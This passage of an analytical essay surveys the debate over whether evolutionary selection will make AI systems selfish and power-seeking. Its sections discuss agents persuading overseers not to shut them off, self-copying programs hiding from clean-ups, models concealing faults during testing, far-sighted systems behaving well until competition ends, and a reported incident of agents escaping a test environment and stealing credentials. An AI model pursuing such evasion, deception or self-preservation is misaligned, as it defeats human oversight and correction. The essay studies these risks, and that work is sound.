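Hendrycks is mainly concerned with choices by developers and customers, and later by AI systems themselves. He expects firms to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because they are cheaper and more efficient than people. At first, people check the results. After months without a mistake they stop checking, and they may give the systems access to bank accounts, control over other systems and the power to hire and fire. Firms that refuse to delegate in this way lose ground to competitors that do.

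He argues that selfish systems will do best in this competition. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. In one of his examples, a company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent may rarely break the law, but it has all the first agent's options and some extra ones. Agents might also persuade their overseers not to switch them off, or become so entangled with power grids and financial systems that nobody can remove them. Once AI systems design their own successors, many generations could pass within minutes, and human influence over them would fade. A careful developer couldn't prevent this alone, because its altruistic agents would lose to other developers' agents.

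Selfishness in this sense is closer to growth for its own sake than to concern for long-run power, because a system can spread its information widely without caring what its successors want. Hendrycks also expects agents to seek power because it helps them achieve their goals, but that argument relies on instrumental convergence rather than selection.

Hendrycks's point about extra options needs a qualification, because being willing to break the law helps an agent spread only if it doesn't drive customers away. He partly answers this by noting that merely appearing useful can be enough to get people to adopt a product. Customers who can't tell a useful system from one that only appears useful will help both to spread.

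### AI development as domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In a typical Darwinian population, small copying errors supply much of the variation, and offspring inherit their traits from one or two parents. AI developers, by contrast, can make large deliberate changes and adopt a competitor's idea at once.

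Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens when lineages mix this much. Useful techniques still spread, so some kind of selection continues. But a technique can spread even if every system that first used it has disappeared, and this reduces selection for systems that preserve themselves.

Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on whether somebody with foresight does the selecting. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet most are friendly, because people don't let dogs that attack them breed. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) treats control over reproduction as the mark of domestication and concludes that people have domesticated today's AI systems. Developers built GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it after outcompeting rivals in the wild. When a chatbot encourages suicide, its makers hurry to change it. Sheep and pigs still struggle when people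 try to kill them, because thousands of years of breeding have not removed the survival instincts they inherited from their wild ancestors. AI systems have no wild ancestors, but Drexler points out that they learn from text written by people, who do have them.

Boudry doesn't expect competition between firms to change this, because firms have to please consumers. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because a reputation for accidents can ruin an airline. Nuclear power also became very safe, largely because the public feared radiation. He argues that even hostile governments would have no use for AI systems that pursued their own desires and might turn on their makers.

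These examples have features that AI may lack. A plane crash harms the airline's own customers, and the news spreads within hours. By contrast, a firm may profit when its AI sales agent misleads other people, and no sudden accident alerts customers when a system slowly makes itself impossible to replace. Customers have little reason to select against products that harm outsiders, and they will struggle to drop a product if its harm appears only after they have come to depend on it.

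Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make superintelligent AI systems seek power and resist being switched off, but only if the systems "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision and compete with one another. Boudry gives an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a vast walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory. The winners use the factory to make more robots like themselves.

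### The demand for a formal model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% but offered only verbal arguments. Cowen asked for a formal model of the kind that biologists and economists routinely build. He wanted it to include people's tendency to spread AI systems that please them, and their ability to make contracts that give an AI system reasons to do what they want.

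A minimal model can include the first of these. Suppose a ruthless system earns its users more than a scrupulous one, which makes its user base grow faster by g per quarter. Each quarter, a fraction h of its users discover that it has harmed them and leave. The logarithm of its odds against the scrupulous system then changes each quarter by roughly

s = g − h

If g is 0.05, the ruthless system spreads when fewer than 5% of its users make this discovery each quarter, and shrinks when more do. Cowen argues that h could be large, since few people want a ruthless assistant. But discoveries may come late, and if nobody notices any harm for five years, the ruthless system's odds grow by a factor of about 2.7. Even if 10% of its users then leave every quarter, it takes another five years to lose what it gained. If users can no longer do without the system, they may not leave at all.

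Cowen's discussion of contracts borrows from economists' work on how to motivate people whose effort can't be fully observed. He thinks people might be able to get the best possible work from an AI system that is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average payoff. If the system dislikes risk, it will do somewhat less than they would like. If it does no work at all, people may stop investing in it, and selection will remove it. These contracts work only if the system wants the payment and has no easier way of getting it. They also have to reward results that people can check, so they offer little protection against a system that only appears useful.

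### The dispute over evolvable AI

The argument revived in April 2026, when two biologists and an AI researcher published *Evolvable AI* in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that in ecosystems, even very simple self-copying programs reliably develop cheating, parasitism and deception. They propose restricting replication and handling model variants as carefully as genetic material.

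They also doubt that breeding is as safe as the comparison with dogs suggests. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute (the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research), animal breeders select traits that don't help the animals escape their control, such as milk yield in cows, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape.

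In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers with the example of chess programs. After decades of selection for better play, they are far stronger than the best human players but no harder to control. The example is limited because a chess program's moves affect only the board, so it can't win more games by evading its operators. But an agent that manages staff or looks for weaknesses in computer networks may be able to improve its results in ways its operators wouldn't allow.

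The HUN-REN summary also warns that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for variants that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a program run without permission, and 100 of them can hide. Each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hiders, so it multiplies the ratio of hiders to ordinary copies by 50. If the survivors grow back to a million between clean-ups, the hiders' share rises from 0.01% to about 0.5% after one clean-up, 20% after two and 93% after three.

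This kind of selection favours copies of an AI system that survive until people next try to find and delete them. A copy with no aims would spread as fast as one with plans for the next century if it hid equally well. Planning ahead would help a copy only if it could predict how people would search for it next.

Boudry thinks somebody will probably release self-copying AI systems eventually, by accident or on purpose. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and he wants well-behaved AI systems to help hunt the feral ones. The comparison holds only if defenders adapt about as fast as the copies, which Müller and his co-authors doubt. AI systems could pass on what they have learned and improve their own designs, instead of waiting for useful mutations as living things do.

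The two sides also disagree about who counts as a breeder. Anyone can copy and change a model whose parameters are public, so hobbyists, platforms and criminals all influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and that people with varied tastes are less likely to produce a single selfish type. If a platform chooses a model because it keeps people scrolling, the harm comes from a human aim, which is to make money. Boudry seems right on this point, though harmful selection may be as hard to stop when people direct it as when nobody does.

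Some cases fall in between. An agent might, for example, start new copies of itself on rented computers, under an account that its owner pays for but rarely checks. The owner could stop the copying at any time but doesn't influence which copies do well. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable criteria for such cases. They propose assessing how capable a whole deployed system is of evolving, as well as how capable or deceptive its model is.

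Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders can judge AI systems only by their behaviour and may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one task out of a million. If its developers test it on 100,000 tasks, they have about a 90% chance of missing the failure. If customers then give it ten million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders have nearly always worked this way, choosing dogs by how they looked and behaved without knowing about genes. But if a dog breeder misses a fault, the likely harm is a bite, and the breeder can remove the dog before it has many descendants.

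### Experiments with an outer loop

Selection among trained systems can favour behaviour that training discourages. David Krueger and co-authors showed this in 2020 with simple learners trained only for immediate reward. When they added a slower outer loop that compared the learners and copied the more successful ones, the learners could come to act for later reward.

A toy example shows why the length of the outer loop matters. At every step, a learner can pay 1 unit and receive 3 units d steps later. Training for immediate reward teaches it not to pay. But if a few learners pay anyway, each of them has gained, after n steps (with n at least d),

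3(n − d) − n = 2n − 3d

Suppose learners can give up 1 unit of reward at each step to receive 3 units ten steps later. Learners that always do this are 6 units behind those that never do after 12 steps, but 10 units ahead after 20. An outer loop that compares totals after 12 steps will therefore replace them, while one that compares totals after 20 steps will copy them. In general, they are ahead once the number of steps exceeds 1.5 times the delay. The outer loop can thus favour some patience, but only towards rewards that arrive before the comparison.

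Two more conditions must hold. The tendency to give up immediate reward for later reward must survive training long enough for the outer loop to copy it. The later reward must also go to the learner that made the sacrifice. If researchers moved the learners to new environments at every step, that reward would go to other learners, just as the antelope spared by prudent lions went to their greedy neighbours.

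Developers run a slow outer loop whenever they compare versions of a product over several months. If they kept whichever version retained the most users, they could end up with one that encouraged people to come back, even though training had scored each answer separately. Drexler worries about a similar process and points to social media algorithms, which firms optimise for engagement and can leave people addicted and polarised. In his view, AI systems that become very good at pleasing people may be a greater danger than systems that try to survive.

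Researchers have since built programs that repeatedly run language models, which are AI systems trained on vast amounts of human writing to produce text. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which Boudry describes, a program picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on programming tasks. The program is more likely to pick agents that do well for further modification. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry calls it breeding, because people chose the tests.

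In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the tests measure success one task at a time, so they don't directly reward an agent for having good descendants. They may do so indirectly, since an agent that writes better code may also write better modifications. But this selects for an ability, which an agent could have without caring what happens to its descendants.

An older system called Tierra comes closer to evolution in the wild. Small programs copy themselves inside a computer and compete for memory and processing time, and nobody sets a test for them. Over many generations, some programs evolved into parasites that exploited others, and then parasites of those parasites evolved. Tierra shows that selection can produce selfish behaviour in software. But its programs don't plan, so their success is better evidence that selection favours multiplying now than that it favours caring about long-run power.

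### Selection or imitation

Even without selection for survival, a language model may act as if it wanted to survive, because it has learned from people who want to survive. Drexler calls this the mimicry channel. Boudry similarly attributes apparent deception and blackmail by language models to their skill at continuing stories. In a scenario about a rogue AI system, a model writes text that fits that role, just as it may declare undying love in a romance.

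Boudry says evidence of selection for deception would have to show deceptive agents outcompeting honest ones over many generations and passing on their deceptiveness. He thinks current selection works in the opposite direction, because developers retrain models they catch deceiving people.

He goes too far when he claims that a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. Suppose two versions of a model have the same fault, and one of them conceals it during testing. Developers who catch the other version may well release and build on the one that fooled them. If this happened repeatedly, and the tendency to conceal faults survived later training, selection from one test to the next would favour deception.

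Self-copying is similarly hard to interpret. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. Müller and colleagues concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but think it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. Exact copies of one model have no inherited differences for selection to act on, so selection could begin only if the copies came to differ in something they passed on, such as their instructions, stored notes or further training.

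Simulations in which language-model agents compete for food or money are hard to interpret because the agents' behaviour may not result from selection. Suppose 100 agents run on the same model, each with its own notes, and 40 of them steal in the first round. Selection inside the simulation can't have caused this, because it hasn't acted yet. The tendency must have come from the model or the instructions.

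Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the simulation twice. In one run, the agents with the most food pass on their notes to the next generation. In the other, randomly chosen agents do. If theft rises from 10% to 40% over 20 generations in the first run but stays near 10% in the second, selection is the likely cause, especially if repeated runs give the same result. If theft is equally common in both, selection isn't the likely cause. Replacing words like "food" and "death" with invented terms would also help show how much the agents rely on familiar stories about survival.

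To find out whether selection favours a longer view, the researchers would also have to vary how long agents wait to benefit from planning. For instance, agents could sow grain that ripens only after ten rounds. If sowers spread when the researchers count the food after 20 rounds but vanish when they count it after five, the simulation would show selection for patience over a definite span, but not that any agent cares what happens after the last round.

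### After the episode ends

Boudry maintains that the goals of digital systems are narrow and short-sighted, and that a language model with no request to answer will stay idle indefinitely. A reader of *What Does AI Want?* objected that agents now pursue goals over increasingly long periods. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes about half the time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimates this at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Tasks of that length require planning, but they are still finite.

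Another reader saw self-preservation in a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. According to this reader, the agents stole credentials and used many short-lived computing environments to avoid detection. But agents might hide this way just to finish their task, so the incident is not evidence that they wanted to keep their access afterwards.

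But good behaviour within an episode isn't evidence that a system has no aims beyond it. Suppose two systems score equally well on every task. One cares about nothing after the task ends. The other wants influence in the distant future and expects developers to keep it only if it scores well. As long as they behave identically, neither training nor developers can favour one over the other. If the far-sighted system gives up points to gain something later, training will discourage that sacrifice, but it won't select against a far-sighted system that doesn't make one. The same was true of the five investors in an earlier section.

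Researchers could offer a system a choice between a higher score on its present task and resources it could keep afterwards. A system that took the resources would show some concern for what happened after the task, though it might have copied that concern from human text. A system that always took the higher score might have no such concern, or it might have worked out that a high score was the best way to get developers to keep it.

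## How long competition must last to decide the matter

A far-sighted AI system that behaves exactly like its rivals can act on its distant aims only once it no longer has to compete. When competition ends, if it ever does, therefore matters to every side of the dispute. Greenblatt expected all survivors to act as if they cared about long-run power, but only if competition never ends. If it ends early, whichever aims survived the first rounds will shape the future, and selection may have had little to do with which ones did.

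### How slow weak selection is

Suppose agents turn all their resources into successors once per generation, but one type first spends a millionth of its resources on keeping humans alive, which does nothing for its growth. It then leaves a millionth fewer successors than its rivals. The number of generations before its numbers halve relative to theirs is

ln 2 / 0.000001 ≈ 693,000

This loss would take about 690,000 steps. If each step were a human generation of 29 years, that would be about 20 million years. It would be about 173,000 years if developers replaced AI systems every three months, but only 79 years for programs that copied themselves every hour. (The 14 million steps mentioned in an earlier section are for the same loss in agents that grow by only 5% per step.)

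The table shows how much faster selection works when kindness uses more resources. The last two columns give the ratio of kind agents to ruthless ones as a percentage of its starting value.

| Fraction of resources spent on kindness | Generations until the ratio halves | Ratio after 100 generations | Ratio after 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A millionth | 693,000 | 99.99% | 99% |
| A thousandth | 693 | 90% | 0.005% |
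| A tenth | 7 | 0.003% | Practically zero |

As a rough rule, n generations of selection barely change the relative numbers of two types if their growth per generation differs by much less than 1/n. In a small population, one type will have taken over by chance long before selection has a noticeable effect. In Krug's model, if kind and ruthless agents start out equally common in a population of 1,000, the kind type has a 49.99% probability of taking over. In a population of ten million, the probability is only 0.7%.

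One participant in the 2024 discussion thought that kindness would require much more than giving up the sunlight humans need. An agent that cared about humans would have to allow for them in all its plans, which would rule out many shortcuts in its calculations. The participant thought this burden would be heaviest at the start, when humanity is largest relative to the AI system. But if the burden shrinks as the system grows, selection against kindness weakens too. Suppose a kind agent and its rivals both double their resources every generation, but the kind agent also gives humans a fixed amount each generation, equal to a thousandth of its initial resources. It falls only about 0.2% behind its rivals, however long the growth continues.

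Sparing humans could also come to require more resources, as in Greenblatt's example of the boiling oceans. If an agent spent a tenth of its resources on shelters for humans, its numbers relative to its rivals would fall to a thousandth of their starting level in about 66 generations. An agent that was only slightly kind would not build the shelters, and the humans would die. It would keep up with its rivals, so selection would not remove its kindness.

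Agents can also lose an aim without selection. Another participant expected AI systems to modify themselves to remove wasteful spending, which might take a single generation. An agent that cares about humans has a reason to keep that concern, but whoever designs its successor may not share it.

### Whether agents learn to coordinate first

The participant who had doubted that kindness would last thought the outcome depended on whether AI systems learned to coordinate before many generations of selection had passed. The participant argued that humans haven't escaped natural selection, since it still favours people who want more children, including men who would like hundreds through sperm donation. AI systems might escape it by making agreements they could trust one another to keep. For instance, they might hand joint decisions to a program they had all checked, or merge their aims into one.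 They could then stop wasting resources on competition, and the aims they held at that point would shape everything afterwards.

The participant would be moderately surprised if superintelligent systems never managed this, because failing would be so wasteful. But they might manage it only after selection had removed any concern for humans. According to the table, if the systems reached agreement after 1,000 generations, kindness that used a millionth of an agent's resources would have declined by only 0.1% relative to agents without it, while kindness that used a hundredth would have almost vanished.

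Greenblatt didn't explain why he was optimistic that AI systems would coordinate before the oceans boiled, but his view requires less than the participant's argument suggests. Kindness can survive hundreds of thousands of generations of competition as long as it puts agents at only a slight disadvantage, so they only need to reach agreement before that disadvantage becomes large.

Coordination might even reduce kindness. Another participant pointed out that if agents never coordinate, some may keep small leftover values that nobody has removed. A majority that wanted the Earth's materials could outvote a few kind systems. But if the systems bargained, the kind ones could probably secure human survival by giving up a little elsewhere, since it would take few resources.

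### Three ways to stop competition

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one where, because of competition, "the world develops in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they could support larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but nobody could choose between the two ways of life for humanity as a whole.

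Competition might matter less today, but Assadi warns that this may not last. Technology has recently changed too fast for practices suited to one level of technology to displace all others before the next level arrived. If progress slows, selection will have longer to work under the same conditions. Stopping competition later may not undo its effects, because by then it may have changed what the people or machines in charge want.

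Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence.

A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that people don't want to spread. No state has ever ruled the whole world, but political units have grown from small bands to superpowers, and a single state might be the next step. It might arise by agreement, or by conquest if one country's economy grew much faster than the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to 95%. But several countries might accelerate together, and nuclear weapons can protect a poor country from a much richer one. A world government might also collapse. If the Earth stays habitable for another 500 million years, a government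 that lasted a million years would rule for only 0.2% of that time.

Competitors can sometimes restrain one another without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit the number of licences. They drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day, and enforced the rules themselves.

Agreements between states are harder to enforce. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war over some land. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of the land, but the other country may refuse, because its rival would then be stronger and could demand more. Assadi considers remedies such as large deposits that a country loses if it breaks a treaty, or robots that both sides build to enforce it.

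He describes a 2015 programming contest that shows how such remedies can fail. Contestants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked honest to expert readers but would accept fakes. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material. Assadi also doubts that AI systems will necessarily be able to prove their intentions by sharing their code. If they resemble today's systems, they may understand their own workings little better than people understand their brains. This is a problem for the participant's hope that AI systems will trust programs they have checked.

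If defence is much easier than attack, a group can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, the sea protected the hunter-gatherers there from farming societies. Distances in space might protect future groups in a similar way, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. But Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will ultimately favour defence. Even if it does, groups may have to give up consumption now to be secure in the distant future, which they may be unwilling to do.

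If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

The second probability assumes that there is no world government, and the third assumes that there is no strong coordination either. Assadi doesn't propose any numbers. If all three probabilities were 50%, the probability of an evolutionary future would be at least 12.5%. If all three were 20%, the minimum would be 0.8%. These figures are minimums because competition could continue even under a world government. But they have to be reduced to account for the chance that humanity dies out or AI systems seize power first.

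The formula gives the chance that competition shapes the future, but not which kind of agent would win. The winners could be patient planners, short-sighted opportunists or agents that only want to grow.

### How an early winner could keep control

Competition could also end because one group's aims become permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers how this could happen with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. An institution run by such systems could store exact descriptions of its aims in many places and correct copying errors. In an unfamiliar situation, it could consult a fresh copy of an original system, whose aims had had no chance to drift. It could also reset its other systems often and have many of them vote on decisions.

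If this institution also dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could watch its potential rivals and stop them from building powerful weapons or escaping into space. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that it could pursue any of a wide range of aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They contrast this outcome with the forecast that intelligent life will spread through the stars and evolve towards maximum reproductive fitness. But they argue only that lasting institutions are feasible, and accept that there are reasonable arguments for the Darwinian forecast. The institution would also need a reliable way to give AI systems the intended aims, which nobody had when they wrote.

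A group might not need all of this technology at the start. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, describes how rulers who could secure power for only ten years might use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. After 17 such terms, they would have ruled for about 1.3 million years. For this to work, the risk of losing power must also fall over time. If the risk stays at 5% per term, the rulers have only a 42% chance of lasting through all 17. If it starts at 10% but halves with each term, they have an 81% chance of lasting through any number of terms.

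Forethought thinks such lasting control is fairly likely to become possible this century. That would leave patient people little time to build up their share of resources. The patient trader in an earlier section, who needed 443 years to go from 1% of total consumption to half, would have only 1.7% if the division of resources became permanent after 50 years. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes the same objection to the idea that patient people will eventually inherit the future. It also suggests that they could gain control faster through trade. For example, impatient people might sell their claims to distant galaxies cheaply in return for comforts now. For this to work, the claims must be secure and people must be able to trade them before the division becomes permanent.

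### Competition inside a single power

The forum essay on whether competition will keep shaping values argues that a single dominant power probably wouldn't end competition. Departments, officials and AI systems inside that power would still compete for resources and influence. If it suppressed all internal competition, it might decay and collapse. Distant colonies could also be hard to govern, since settlers might leave at close to the speed of light.

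Assadi mentions Hanson's related worry that organisms, firms, legal systems and software all tend to decay, and that a world government without rivals might perform worse and worse. Decay alone need not remove such a government. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a world dictatorship could stagnate economically and scientifically without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation could even make it more stable. Decay could still endanger the government by leaving it unable to suppress a revolt or survive a natural disaster.

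The effects of internal competition depend on who sets its terms. A ruler might hold contests between departments to find the one that best served the ruler's aims, much as breeders choose among dogs. But departments could also gain in ways the ruler didn't intend. Suppose the budgets of departments that exaggerate their needs grow by 1% a year relative to those of honest ones. After 500 years, the ratio between the two would be about 145 times its starting value. If the ruler restored the original division of money every ten years, the exaggerators would never gain more than about 10% on the honest departments.

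The resets that Finnveden and colleagues propose could therefore overcome even persistent internal selection, as long as those who carry them out remain loyal. If they become disloyal, a slight internal advantage could eventually change what the whole institution does, even without an outside rival. Distance also slows these checks. If a colony changed, a reply from a ruler 1,000 light years away would take at least 2,000 years to arrive, so a trustworthy overseer would have to travel with the colonists.

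### If competition stops early, late or never

If competition ends early, it favours whichever agents are ahead at the time. An agent that has been using up its reserves may win because competition stops before they run out, as the view that selection favours short-term survival would suggest. The pursuit of growth for its own sake may also not have spread far by then. In the earlier example, agents that accepted any successor grew faster by 0.04 per generation, but if they start with a 1% share, they reach only about 7% after 50 generations.

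According to the case for long-run power, far-sighted agents who know that competition will end early should spend their reserves to be ahead when it does, since controlling the future is worth far more to them than anything they have saved. They would then look as reckless as their short-sighted rivals. But if the end comes as a surprise, they may be left with full reserves and little power.

If competition lasts a million generations, selection has time to act on much smaller differences. Far-sighted agents should have spread if foresight gave them even a small net advantage, but they should be nearly gone if planning used more resources than it gained. Short-sighted agents could still survive where the future harm they caused fell mainly on others, or where new ones kept appearing, as with the self-fertilising nightshades. Growers would have displaced agents that used a large share of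 their resources to control their successors' aims, unless designs had settled and such control took few resources. If kindness used a millionth of an agent's resources each generation, the ratio of kind to ruthless agents would still be 37% of its starting value. Once competition ended, the surviving kind agents could act on their aims, while the growers would have no other use for what they had won.

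Competition cannot last forever, because usable resources will eventually run out. But over a long enough period, even a disadvantage of one part in a million would be decisive. Greenblatt expects all systems to end up acting much as if they cared only about long-run power. On the third view, they will end up multiplying with little concern for what their successors want, because any lasting effort to preserve aims slows growth. A defender of short-term survival can reply that the next round never stops mattering for any agent, and that new short-sighted variants may keep arising and doing well for a while.

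Endless competition also undermines the plan of winning first and pursuing other aims later. Shulman's Eudaimonians can postpone happy lives only because their expansion eventually ends. If it never ended, they would have to postpone them forever or accept a shrinking share of the universe.
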